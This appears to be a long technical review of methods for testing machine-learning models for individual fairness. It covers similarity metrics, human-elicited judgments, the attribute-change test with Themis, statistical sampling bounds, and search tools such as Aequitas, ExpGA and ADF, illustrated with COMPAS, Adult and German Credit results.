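The method needs the protected attribute only to build the metric, so a tester can examine a model that never receives that attribute. It can also catch proxies that nobody listed. On Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues built the subspace from the column for sex, the column for race and a classifier that predicts sex. They did not add the difference between husband and wife as a separate direction. A network trained to be fair under this metric still gave husbands and wives with otherwise identical records the same decision 93.4 percent of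 the time, compared with 84.8 percent for an ordinary network. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, was 78.9 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the ordinary network. The metric ignores the race column, but because they fitted no classifier for race, it gives full weight to any proxies for race outside the ignored directions.

A feature can predict a protected attribute and also be relevant to the decision. If weekly working hours help to predict sex, the metric discounts differences in hours, even where hours directly affect someone's ability to repay a loan. The calculation doesn't distinguish unfair proxies from legitimate reasons, so someone has to read the coefficients and decide. The classifier is also linear, so it can't detect a proxy that works only through a combination of features, such as a job title associated with one sex in one industry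 and the other sex elsewhere. The method weights all the remaining directions equally, so the choices of units and codes still affect the metric.

When nobody has recorded the protected attribute, Yurochkin and colleagues start from groups of people whom someone has judged comparable. They subtract each group's average, which leaves the differences between comparable people. They then estimate the subspace from these differences using factor analysis, a technique for finding the main directions of variation. Shah also cites 2020 work by Mukherjee and colleagues that estimates a metric from learned invariances, meaning changes to a record that should make no difference.

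The groups used to build the metric must be broad enough. Yurochkin and colleagues wanted a text model to rate all personal names equally positively. With a metric built from the 94 names used in the evaluation, the gap between the ratings of White and Black names was 0.11, compared with 0.30 for a metric built from about 11,000 baby names from New York. But on a pair of sentences about Italian and Mexican food, which neither list covered, the gap was 1.11 with the narrow list and 0.23 with the broad one. They warn that expert knowledge can be too specific to generalise.

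### Asking people who is similar

Data can show which features are correlated, but not which differences between people should count. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning can largely build the distances between people in the same group, but that comparisons across groups may need human insight. They imagine a panel of experts who can state the right distance for any pair, and leave open how many questions the panel would have to answer before every distance is known to within a given factor. Asking about every pair is impractical even for a dataset as small as German Credit.

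Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, reduces the work by asking easier questions. People find it hard to say that two applicants are 0.3 apart, but easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third. The method picks one person r as a representative and uses such comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. It then asks the judge for numerical distances at the two ends of the sorted list. If they differ by more than a chosen error α, it splits the list in half and repeats the process on each half. Otherwise everyone in that stretch gets the same distance from r. The estimated distance between any two people is

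d′(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

For N people, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N log N, while the number of numerical distances grows only with the larger of 1/α and log N. Sorting 1,000 people for a single representative takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, which is about 28 hours of work at ten seconds per comparison.

The triangle inequality ensures that d′ exceeds the true distance by at most α, but d′ can be far too small. Two people who are both 0.4 from r get an estimated distance of 0, although they could be as much as 0.8 apart. Using several representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the error. Ilvento designed the method for building fair classifiers, where underestimates are safe because they only make the condition stricter. In testing, a model that passes under d′ also passes under the judge's own metric, to within α, but a model may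 fail only because d′ underestimated a distance.

Kim and colleagues ask less of the experts, who only give distances for a random sample of pairs. Such a sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair, but it can support their weaker requirement on averages over sets of pairs. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it. Halving the slack τ quadruples the sample size, and it increases tenfold if the smallest set covers 1 percent of pairs instead of 10 percent.

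Ilvento's main results assume a single judge, or several who agree on everything, whose answers are consistent and never change. Surveys of real people don't fit these assumptions. For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the answers of the 20 who passed quality checks. Each person read about 200 COMPAS defendants and answered three questions on each: how likely the defendant was to reoffend, whether to grant bail, and how confident they were in their bail decision. The researchers treated defendants with the same or nearby reoffending ratings as similar and fitted Mahalanobis distances to these similarity judgments.

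The survey had no question about who deserved similar treatment. Respondents also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, which gave them a reason to predict well rather than to judge fairly. A metric learned from their answers may reproduce any prejudice in their predictions. Wang and colleagues give no overall measure of agreement, but the bail answers varied widely. Some respondents would have released none of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while others would have released up to 76.5 percent.

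The learned metrics matched the respondents' held-out ratings only slightly better than Euclidean distance did, though they were clearly better at ordering pairs by similarity. Wang and colleagues also ran a test with COMPAS's own scores in place of the survey answers. Euclidean distance put between 31 and 40 percent of comparisons in the wrong order, and the better of the learned metrics put between 29 and 38 percent in the wrong order. The gaps of 2 to 5 points are close to the variation between repeated runs, although Wang and colleagues call the margin large.

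Shah asked ten annotators whether a risk assessment system should treat the two people in a pair similarly, using 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of White defendants from the COMPAS data. The profile cards left out race, although the heading named the group. Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the White ones. If annotators gave both answers equally often, these values would mean that two annotators agreed on about three pairs in four.

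Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance for each group so that the predicted chance of a "similar" verdict is 92 percent at distance 0.5, 50 percent at distance 1 and 8 percent at distance 1.5. This turns yes-or-no answers into distances, but someone must still decide how much outcomes may differ. To set that limit, Shah recruited 30 Black and 30 White respondents, showed each of them 200 pairs within distance 1 with their risk scores, and asked whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent accepted a gap of 0.039 half the time, and the typical White respondent a gap of 0.063. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.40 in the first panel and 0.43 in the second. The difference between the panels may be chance. Each panel also judged defendants of its own race, so the difference could just as easily come from the defendants as from the respondents. The instructions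 told everyone that the pairs were similar, so the answers do not test the fitted distances.

The limits people set on acceptable score gaps also apply only to the scale of the scores they saw. Shah took a model in which 22 percent of sampled close pairs exceeded the elicited limits and divided every score's distance from 0.5 by ten. The sample then contained no violations, but every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 stayed the same.

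### Judging pairs without a metric

Some researchers work directly with the judgements instead of distances. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS records and asked whether a model should treat the two people equally. The records included race, and the students received no guidance on what fairness means. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints, which the researchers imposed on a model. The answers need not fit any metric, so a student can say that A and B deserve equal treatment, and that B and C do too, but that A and C do not.

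Jung and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed, but they measured how much each student's demands reduced accuracy. When they allowed scores to differ by 0.3 within a constrained pair, models for students who had set about 16 constraints varied in error by nearly 8 percentage points, so the kind of pair a student picked mattered as well as the number. For the whole group, a model that ignored roughly a quarter of the constraints was as accurate as an unconstrained one. Jung and colleagues stress that the students had no stake in COMPAS, and would want people such as prison inmates to answer before anyone drew policy conclusions.

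Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, ask even less of the judge. In each round, a model scores a small batch of people. An auditor looks at the scores and either names one pair that the model has treated too differently or reports nothing. The auditor never states a distance. The analysis assumes that the auditor's objections are based on some distance, but that distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality and may change between rounds. Earlier work by Gillen and colleagues required the auditor to report every violation and assumed a Mahalanobis distance.

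Bechavod and colleagues prove that a model can learn from these objections. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly as √T, so the share of rounds with a violation shrinks. If people arrive at random from a fixed population, the average of the models over time is fair on most pairs, including pairs that the auditor never saw. The share of unfair pairs falls at least as fast as 1/T^{1/4}, up to a constant, so cutting the guaranteed share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

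These results concern a model that is still learning. Someone testing a finished model can use the same kind of auditor to collect objectionable pairs, and each pair is a finding in itself. Without a metric, though, the tester has no rule to apply to people the auditor hasn't compared, so a computer can't search for more violations.

### Checks before the audit

A tester can check a similarity metric against people's judgments before using it to test a model. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a study design that a tester could copy. The researchers took 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland court records. A similarity function rated the defendants in each pair as highly similar, but a model had placed them in different risk classes. In one pair, both people had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single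 conviction and the other had two. The researchers asked 234 people whether the different predictions were fair. An answer of "fair" counts against the similarity function, because the respondent accepts different treatment for two people the function rated as similar.

All the respondents saw the defendants' criminal history, and three of the four groups also saw either race, sex or age. The share of "fair" answers was 54 percent with criminal history alone and between 54 and 58 percent in the other groups, with no significant differences. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude, relying more on written comments and legal arguments than on the ratings, that a similarity function should include age and sex and leave out race. The 54 percent is more worrying for a tester. Either people found these pairs less similar than the function's output implied, or they trusted the model to have a good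 reason.

This design can only reveal distances that are too small. To find distances that are too large, the tester should also sample pairs that the metric puts far apart and ask domain experts whether any deserve similar treatment. Mixing close and distant pairs and hiding the distances keeps the metric from influencing the experts' answers. The sample has to be reasonably large, because even if experts accept all of 30 randomly chosen close pairs, they might still reject up to about 10 percent of all close pairs. At least two experts should judge the same pairs, because their level of agreement limits how well any metric can match their judgments.

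The tester can also check the metric by computer, listing which features contribute most to the distance in each sampled pair, then changing the units and category codes to see whether the same pairs remain close. For a learned metric, it makes sense to hold back some of the judgements, as Wang and colleagues did with 60 of their 200 defendants, and compare the metric's errors on those judgements with the errors of plain Euclidean distance. For a sensitive subspace, the coefficients show which features the metric discounts, and someone who knows the task can object if it discounts the wrong ones.

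The tester should also compute the Earthmover distance between protected groups, which limits the gap in approval rates that the condition allows. If this distance is close to 1, the metric permits almost any disparity between the groups, so passing the test would offer them little protection. Finally, the tester should publish the metric, the tolerance and the reasons for both before querying the model. Later revisions are legitimate, but a tester who adjusts the distances after seeing the violations can make almost any model pass.

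## Changing only the protected attribute and counting changed outcomes

The attribute-change test takes a record, changes only its protected attributes, and checks whether the model's decision changes. It is the special case of the Lipschitz condition that compares only people who match in every unprotected column. The testing literature uses the term "individual discriminatory instance" for a record that fails the test.

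Most tools use this test. Chen and colleagues, who call the requirement causal fairness, list 24 papers on generating test inputs at random, by search or by formal verification, and 21 of them use the test. It is easy to automate because it only checks whether the model's answer stays the same when the protected attribute changes. To test ordinary software, someone has to know the correct answer for each input. Here a computer can generate and check any number of records without anyone having to know who deserves a loan.

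Raw counts of failures are hard to compare between tools. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, for example, counts both members of a failing pair, so two failing pairs count as four instances. The share of tested records that fail is more informative.

### An example with income and one protected attribute

Suppose a bank approves a loan if

0.8·income − 0.3·g − 1 ≥ 0,

where income is in tens of thousands of dollars and g is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. Applicants with g = 0 need an income of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. Applicants with g = 1 need at least 1.3/0.8 = 1.625. The table shows the left-hand side of the formula for three applicants, first with g = 0 and then with g = 1.

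| Income | g = 0 | g = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.50 | Refused both times |
| 1.40 | 0.12 | −0.18 | Changes |
| 3.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 | Approved both times |

The decision depends on g for incomes from 1.25 up to, but not including, 1.625. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 5, that range contains 0.375/5 = 7.5 percent of applicants. This share is the causal discrimination score.

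The formula takes 0.3 off the result of every applicant with g = 1, but only those near the cut-off lose a loan because of it. If the bank uses the logistic function to turn the result into a probability of approval, the applicant with an income of 3.00 has a 0.80 chance with g = 0 and a 0.75 chance with g = 1. The original condition requires two people at distance zero to have identical chances, so it now fails for every applicant. A tester who can see scores should compare them as well as decisions.

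Because the test never compares people with different incomes, a bank could approve only applicants whose income in dollars is an even number and still pass.

In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a logistic regression on German Credit and compared each test applicant with copies whose age was changed by 5 to 25 years. They defined the distance between two applicants as their age difference divided by 56, the largest age difference in the data. The model violated the Lipschitz condition for no applicants at 5 years, 0.5 percent at 10 years and 6.7 percent at 25 years. A test that changes only sex would include none of these pairs.

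### Models without the protected column always pass

A model that never receives the protected attribute always passes the test, even if it uses a proxy for that attribute. Suppose the bank replaces g in its formula with z, which is 1 for certain postcodes and 0 for the rest. z equals g for 90 percent of people, and incomes in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 5. The bank now approves 74.25 percent of people with g = 0 and 68.25 percent of people with g = 1. The gap between the groups has shrunk only from 7.5 points to 6, but the causal discrimination score has fallen from 7.5 percent to zero.

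Verma and Rubin found that changing gender in their German Credit records altered 8.8 percent of the model's decisions, though that dataset's codes for sex are unreliable. When they retrained the model without the gender features and repeated the test, no decisions changed. They misread this as a sign that no other feature was acting as a proxy for gender. The result would have been zero even if another column had matched gender perfectly, because the model no longer used the gender features that the test changed.

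In 2016, Amazon used software to choose where to offer free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often while serving every neighbourhood around them. In *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (2017), Galhotra, Brun and Meliou write that their tool, the first to measure causal discrimination, could have detected the problem before release. The tool would have had to compare delivery rates between groups in a realistic population, because the software had no race input to change.

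One remedy is to change the protected attribute and the features that depend on it together. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does this for some of the programs it tests. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter version, counterfactual fairness, which changes every feature that the protected attribute causally affects. In the postcode example, this requires knowing how a person's postcode would differ if they belonged to another group, and such causal knowledge is often missing. Another option is to use a similarity metric that discounts proxies, which can reveal violations even in a model that receives neither race nor gender.

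### How Themis estimates the score

Galhotra and colleagues' tool, Themis, needs only black-box access. It estimates the causal discrimination score in five steps:

1. The tester supplies the program and a schema, which lists every feature and its allowed values. Themis handles only categories, so the tester must divide features such as age and income into bands.
2. Themis creates a row by picking a value for each feature at random, with every value equally likely.
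3. It runs the program on the row, then on copies with other combinations of the chosen protected attributes, and stops at the first copy that gets a different decision.
4. If any copy gets a different decision, the row counts as a failure.
5. Themis repeats this until its estimate is precise enough, then reports the share of rows that failed.

It also computes a group score, which is the highest group approval rate minus the lowest. It caches every result, so it never has to rerun a row for a different score or set of attributes.

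*Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates its tool on a small invented loan program with three income bands, which are up to $50,000, $50,000 to $100,000, and above $100,000. If the applicant's race is "green" or "orange", the program refuses the lowest band and approves the other two. For any other race, it refuses the middle band and approves the other two. Changing race can therefore alter the decision in the lower two bands, so if all bands are equally likely, the true causal score is two thirds. The tool estimated it at 66.9 percent. The true group score for race is zero, because the program approves two of the three bands for every race.

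For an attribute with two values, such as g, the relationship between the scores is simple. Let a be the share of rows that the model approves only with g = 0, and b the share that it approves only with g = 1. Then

causal score = a + b, and group score = |a − b|.

Changes in opposite directions add up in the causal score and cancel in the group score. In the income example, a is 7.5 percent and b is zero, so both scores are 7.5 percent. The causal score is never smaller than the group score, which Galhotra and colleagues state as a theorem for attributes with any number of values. This holds only when both groups have the same mix of other features, as they do when Themis draws rows at random. In a real population, differences in income or postcode can produce a group gap even when the causal score is zero.

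The group score can also miss a proxy when the rows are random. Themis would draw g and the postcode z independently, so half of each group would have z = 1. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 71.25 percent, and the bank's postcode rule would score zero on both measures.

### When to stop sampling

After a minimum number of rows, Themis calculates a margin of error for the share p that have failed so far:

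margin = z√(p(1 − p)/r).

Here r is the number of rows tested and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent, 2.576 for 99 percent). Themis stops when the margin falls below a limit set by the tester. At 99 percent confidence with a limit of 0.05, a share of 0.11 requires

r = (2.576/0.05)² × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 260 rows.

Estimating a share of 0.50 would take 664 rows, but a share of 0.02 would take only 53. The tool therefore tests the fewest rows when violations are rare. With a margin of 5 points, an estimate of 2 percent means little more than that the true share is probably below 7 percent.

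If no row has failed, p and the margin are both zero, however few rows Themis has tried, so it stops as soon as it passes its minimum. Suppose that minimum is 100 rows and the true score is 1 percent. The chance that none of the 100 rows fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and Themis would then report a score of zero with a margin of zero.

An exact bound avoids this error. If the true share of failing rows is q, the chance that n independent random rows all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

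q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 rows without a failure, the tester can say only that the score is probably below 3 percent. Drug researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in a trial. For n rows, the bound is 3/n at 95 percent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the bound is about 4.6/n.

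The margin is also unreliable when only a few rows have failed. With one failure in 100 rows, the formula gives a 95 percent range from about −1 to 3 percent, although a share can't be negative. The exact binomial range is 0.03 to 5.4 percent. Checking the margin after every row makes it even less reliable, because the tool is more likely to stop when chance has made p too low. A tester can avoid these problems by fixing the number of rows in advance and reporting an exact interval.

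### What Themis found in 20 systems

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 systems built with eight learning methods. Four of the methods came from research on fair learning, and each produced three systems: two trained on Adult, one to be fair by gender and one by race, and a third trained on German Credit to be fair by gender. The other four were ordinary methods, each trained once on each dataset. The training samples had about 15,500 people from Adult and 600 from German Credit, with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes.

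The table gives some of the scores.

| System | Attribute changed | Causal score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, fair by gender, Adult | Gender | 11.27% | 0.52% |
| Decision tree, fair by gender, Adult | Race | 38.40% | 36.55% |
| Naive Bayes, fair by race, Adult | Gender | 34.50% | 35.20% |
| Logistic regression, fair by race, Adult | Gender | 7.20% | 8.90% |
| Logistic regression, fair by race, Adult | Race | 1.13% | 2.10% |
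| Ordinary logistic regression, German Credit | Gender | 2.41% | 3.94% |

The decision tree trained to be fair by gender had almost equal approval rates for men and women, yet changing gender altered its decision for 11.27 percent of rows. The two scores imply that about 5.9 percent of rows did better as one gender and 5.4 percent as the other. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40 percent for race, which it was not trained to protect. Naive Bayes trained to be fair by race had a similar problem with gender.

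Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the fair-learning methods did better than ordinary ones. No ordinary system had a causal score above 2.80 percent for race or gender. But the fair-learning methods aimed to equalise group rates in real data, and the causal scores come from randomly generated rows, so a high score doesn't show that a method missed its own target.

In the last four rows of the table, the group score exceeds the causal score, which contradicts the theorem. The full results contain seven such entries, with differences of up to 1.7 percentage points. Sampling error is the likely cause, since the theorem applies to exact scores and Themis only estimates them. Themis draws separate random rows for each group, so two groups with identical true rates will usually show a small gap. With 260 rows per group and true approval rates of 50 percent, the average gap from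 chance alone is about 3.5 points. The published table gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so a reader can't tell how much of any small score is due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the difference between 11.27 and 0.52 percent.

Themis can also search for sets of attributes whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Adult has 13 features in these experiments, which form 8,191 possible sets. To keep the search manageable, Themis skips every larger set that contains one already over the threshold. It can skip them because adding attributes to a set never lowers its score. If changing race alone alters the decision for a row, a search over both race and gender will find that change too.

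In a search for sets with scores of at least 75 percent, pruning reduced the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average. A few systems account for much of that average. The number of tests fell from 205,000 to 279 for one system, but by less than a fifth for others. Pruning eliminates the most tests when a model has high scores for small sets, because those sets rule out the most combinations.

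Scores for large sets are easy to misread. One ordinary system trained on Adult scored 98.1 percent for country and race together, which means that for nearly every row, at least one other combination of country and race changed the decision. Themis has many combinations to try because there are dozens of countries and several races. If there were 200 combinations and each independently changed the decision for only 2 percent of rows, 98 percent of rows would still fail. For the same reason, scores for race and gender are not directly comparable when race has more values.

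### Random rows and real people

The 11.27 percent is a share of randomly generated rows, though Galhotra and colleagues describe it as a share of individuals. A tool that picks every value with equal probability generates 80-year-olds as often as 40-year-olds and does not reproduce the correlations between features. The score depends heavily on how the generated values are distributed. In the income example, an even spread of incomes gave a score of 7.5 percent. If incomes instead follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula changes its decision for 29 percent of applicants. If the mean is 3, the share is 0.3 percent.

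Themis can run on a test set or a description of the expected population instead of random rows. Galhotra and colleagues call the result apparent discrimination. Themis gives no confidence level for this result, because its accuracy depends on the quality of the tester's sample or description. A realistic sample shows how many current applicants the fault affects, while random rows can reveal faults that would affect people unlike the current applicants. A tester who can run both should report the results separately.

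Many tests use existing records. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), for instance, measures the percentage of a dataset's records that fail. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that tools for finding failing inputs typically report that such inputs exist but do not test whether disparities between groups are statistically significant.

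*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) adds a significance test. Joshi trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice to predict whether people released from prison would reoffend. Joshi then switched the recorded race of each of 25,750 people between Black and White and checked whether the prediction changed.

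| Model | Changed predictions | Better when recorded as Black | Better when recorded as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69 (0.3%) | 27 | 42 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 619 (2.4%) | 619 | 0 |
| Random forest | 681 (2.6%) | 320 | 361 |
| Gradient boosting | 717 (2.8%) | 585 | 132 |

For linear discriminant analysis, every changed outcome favoured the record marked Black. Yet the model predicted "will not reoffend" 4.9 percentage points more often for White people than for Black people, because the other features differed between the groups. A tester who reported only the changed outcomes would mislead readers about how the model treats Black people as a group.

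Joshi used McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. The difference was not significant for the random forest, where the two counts were nearly equal, but changing race still changed the prediction for 681 people. A change in either direction violates individual fairness, so a tester should report both counts rather than rely on this test.

### How many samples a rare violation needs

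The exact bound also shows how many random rows a tester needs to find a rare fault. If one row in 10,000 fails, about 30,000 rows give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Estimating that failure rate to within a tenth of its value, at 95 percent confidence, takes far more rows, about 3.8 million. Each row also needs at least one extra query for the changed copy.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. A table with 20 features that each take five values has about 95 trillion possible rows. If one in a million fails, that is 95 million rows, and a tester would need about 3 million random rows for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Chen and colleagues report that the low success rate of random generation led later researchers to use directed search.

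Sampling gets harder when the metric also compares people with different unprotected features. The 499,500 pairs in a sample of 1,000 people are not independent, because each person appears in 999 of them, and one unusual person could account for hundreds of violations. Rothblum and Yona solve this by matching people so that each belongs to exactly one pair, which gives 500 independent pairs. If none violates the condition, the 95 percent bound on the share of violating pairs is 3/500, or 0.6 percent. Using 499,500 in the formula would wrongly make the bound about a thousand times smaller.

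Kim and colleagues note that a sample of experts' distances can't guarantee the condition for every pair. The same is true of a sample of a model's outcomes, because a pair outside the sample can violate the condition without affecting anything the tester has observed.

Kim and colleagues' weaker guarantee applies to averages over sets of pairs. They suggest using sets that simple rules can pick out, such as combinations of a few features or short decision trees. They also prove that every method needs more samples as the logarithm of the number of sets grows, unless its predictions are nearly useless.

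A tester can apply the same idea to the attribute-change test by checking subgroups such as unmarried renters under 30. If n random rows from one subgroup all pass, the 95 percent bound on its failure rate is 3/n. To make the bound hold for 1,000 subgroups at once, the tester divides the 5 percent chance of error among them, which raises the bound to 9.9/n. For a million subgroups it is 16.8/n. Small subgroups add the most work, because if the tester draws rows from the whole population, a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of it needs about 100 times as many draws to supply the same n.

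## Searching for violating pairs

Random sampling tends to miss rare violations because a table allows so many different rows. The eight datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* have between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible rows. At a million queries a second, trying every possible row would take about nine seconds for the smallest dataset and about 130 years for the largest, which has only 19 features.

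Trying every row is best when feasible, because the result is exact. For larger tables, a directed search uses earlier results to choose which row to try next. It can find thousands of violations in the time random sampling takes to find a few. However, it mostly tries rows where violations are likely, so the share of tried rows that fail doesn't show how common violations are.

The main tools check each row with the attribute-change test, so they find no violations in a model that never receives the protected attribute. A tester with a similarity metric could run the same kind of search but score each pair by how much the difference in outcomes exceeds what the metric allows.

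### Finding one violation, then its neighbours

In the earlier bank example, applicants with incomes between the two groups' cut-offs, 1.25 and 1.625, fail the test. A model with many features also has a separate boundary for each value of the protected attribute, and the failing rows lie in the gaps between these boundaries. A search first has to move a row into a gap, and can then explore the gap from there.

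Most tools work in two phases. The global phase searches the whole table for initial violations, and the local phase makes small changes to each one to find more. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing the starting rows, or seeds, as a separate stage before both.

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay introduced the two phases with their tool Aequitas in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018). They justify the local phase on the grounds that most models are robust, meaning that a small change to a row rarely changes the output much. If a model approves a man and refuses an otherwise identical woman, it will probably make the same decisions when both are a year older. If it does, the new pair is a second violation.

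### Black-box searches: Aequitas, SG and ExpGA

Aequitas needs only the model's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Draw rows at random, with every value equally likely.
2. Change the protected attributes of each row and keep the row if the output changes by more than a threshold that the tester has set.
3. Take a row that failed, pick one of its unprotected features, move that feature one step up or down, and test again.
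4. If steps in one direction keep producing failures, choose that direction more often. If changes to one feature keep producing failures, choose that feature more often.

Udeshi and colleagues describe three versions of Aequitas, which differ in the last step. The simplest does no learning, the second learns which direction to move a feature's value, and the third also learns which feature to change. They tried Aequitas on six classifiers, including one designed to be fair, and up to 70 percent of the rows it generated failed the fairness test.

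The method depends on random sampling to find the first violations. When violations are very rare, sampling may find none, which leaves the local phase without a starting point. Sampling finds a violation with very high probability only when violations are fairly common, although Udeshi and colleagues write that it does so if any exists.

Aequitas keeps a single set of probabilities for the whole table, so it also applies what it learns from one row to the others. But a change in working hours might keep one person inside the gap and push another out of it.

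SG, short for symbolic generation, replaces random changes with logical reasoning. Symbolic execution is a way of testing ordinary programs. It collects the conditions that lead a program down one path, reverses one of them, and solves for an input that takes a different path. A neural network has no such readable list of conditions, so *Automated Test Generation to Detect* (2018) gets one from a local explanation, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single row. SG takes these steps:

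1. Group the dataset's rows into clusters of similar rows and take seeds from each cluster in turn.
2. Create small variations of a seed, query the model on them, and fit a decision tree to the answers.
3. Read off the conditions that the seed meets on its way through the tree, such as "income above 3" and "age under 40".
4. Reverse one condition and have a constraint solver find a row that meets the new list.
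5. Test that row. If it fails, search around it. Either way, add the new rows to a queue and continue with the most promising.

SG can reach parts of the table that random changes would probably miss, but it depends on the tree approximating the model closely. It is also slow because it has to build trees and solve constraints.

ExpGA, the tool of Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, needs the model's predicted probabilities as well as its decisions. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes random changes. ExpGA applies this to rows:

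1. Explain the model's decision on each row of the dataset and rank the features by importance. Keep the row as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough.
2. Score each seed by its fitness, which is the difference between its predicted probabilities under two values of the protected attribute.
3. Select rows for the next generation at random, with chances proportional to their fitness.
4. Swap blocks of features between pairs of rows.
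5. Change each unprotected feature with a probability of 5 percent.
6. Test every new row, record the failures, and repeat from the scoring step.

Fitness guides the search even before any decision changes. In the bank example, the applicant with an income of 3.00 passes the attribute-change test, but ExpGA measures the gap of 0.05 between the two chances of approval and favours rows with wider gaps. This relies on wide gaps leading towards a changed decision, which can fail because a row's two probabilities can differ widely but both be far from the cut-off, or differ only slightly and fall on opposite sides of it.

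Fan and colleagues set the standard for seeds so that about a fifth of rows qualify, which is a lower standard than "explanation-guided" suggests. In German Credit, this meant accepting rows where the protected attribute ranked as low as about 14th of 20 features. Most of the method's effectiveness comes from the genetic algorithm. When Fan and colleagues kept the seeds but replaced the algorithm with random exploration, no more than 6 percent of the generated rows failed, and each failure took six times as long to find.

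### ADF: following the gradients

A tester with white-box access to a neural network can calculate, rather than guess, how to change an input to search for a violating pair. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this called ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder). It adapts a technique from security research, where attackers use gradients to find small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer.

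ADF's global phase starts from rows in the dataset. It clusters the rows and takes seeds from each cluster in turn, so that the seeds cover different kinds of people. For each seed x, it then does the following:

1. Try every other combination of protected attributes. If any of them changes the decision, x is already a violation and goes to the local phase.
2. Otherwise, choose the altered copy x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
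3. Calculate the gradients g and g′ of the network's loss for x and x′. The loss measures the network's error, so following its gradient pushes a row towards a different answer.
4. For each unprotected feature, compare the signs of the two gradients. If they agree, move the feature one step in that direction in both rows. If they disagree, leave it alone.
5. Bring any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeat up to ten times.

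ADF uses the gradients at both x and x′ because an ordinary attack uses only the gradient at x. If x and x′ are close together, that attack may push both across the boundary, and they will still get the same decision.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the seed row describes a man in the Adult dataset who works 40 hours a week. Changing his sex does not change the prediction. ADF raises two category codes by one, lowers another by one, and raises his hours to 41. It also lowers the country code from 100, which stands for a missing value, to 39, the highest code for a real country. Changing sex in the new row does change the prediction.

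A search of this kind can miss violations if its steps are too large. Suppose it starts from an income of 3.00 in the bank example and moves towards refusal. With steps of 0.5, it reaches 1.50 on the third step and finds a violation. With steps of 1, it goes from 2.00 to 1.00 and skips the gap. ADF moves each feature by one unit at a time, so it can also miss a narrow gap.

The local phase uses gradients for the opposite purpose. Once a pair has different decisions, ADF tries to change the pair without changing either decision, so it favours features that barely affect the output. It picks feature i with probability proportional to

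1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|),

and never picks a protected attribute. It then moves the chosen feature one step up or down at random and tests the result. In the example, weekly hours had a 61 percent chance of selection. Lowering them from 41 back to 40 gave another violation.

This makes the local phase productive, but many of the violations it finds are nearly the same. The man who works 41 hours and the man who works 40 count as two discriminatory instances, though both probably reflect one fault in the network.

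### What EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE change

EIDIG keeps ADF's two phases but changes how it computes and uses gradients. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* that EIDIG takes the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss, which requires less computation. In the global phase, it adds momentum, so each step also depends on the steps before it and the search is less likely to get stuck. In the local phase, it reuses earlier gradients instead of recalculating them for every row.

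*Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeuronFair identifies the neurons whose activation differs most between the two members of a pair, then generates rows that increase this difference. NeuronFair can also test images and text, where the protected attribute may not be a separate column, but this advantage matters little for a table with a column for sex.

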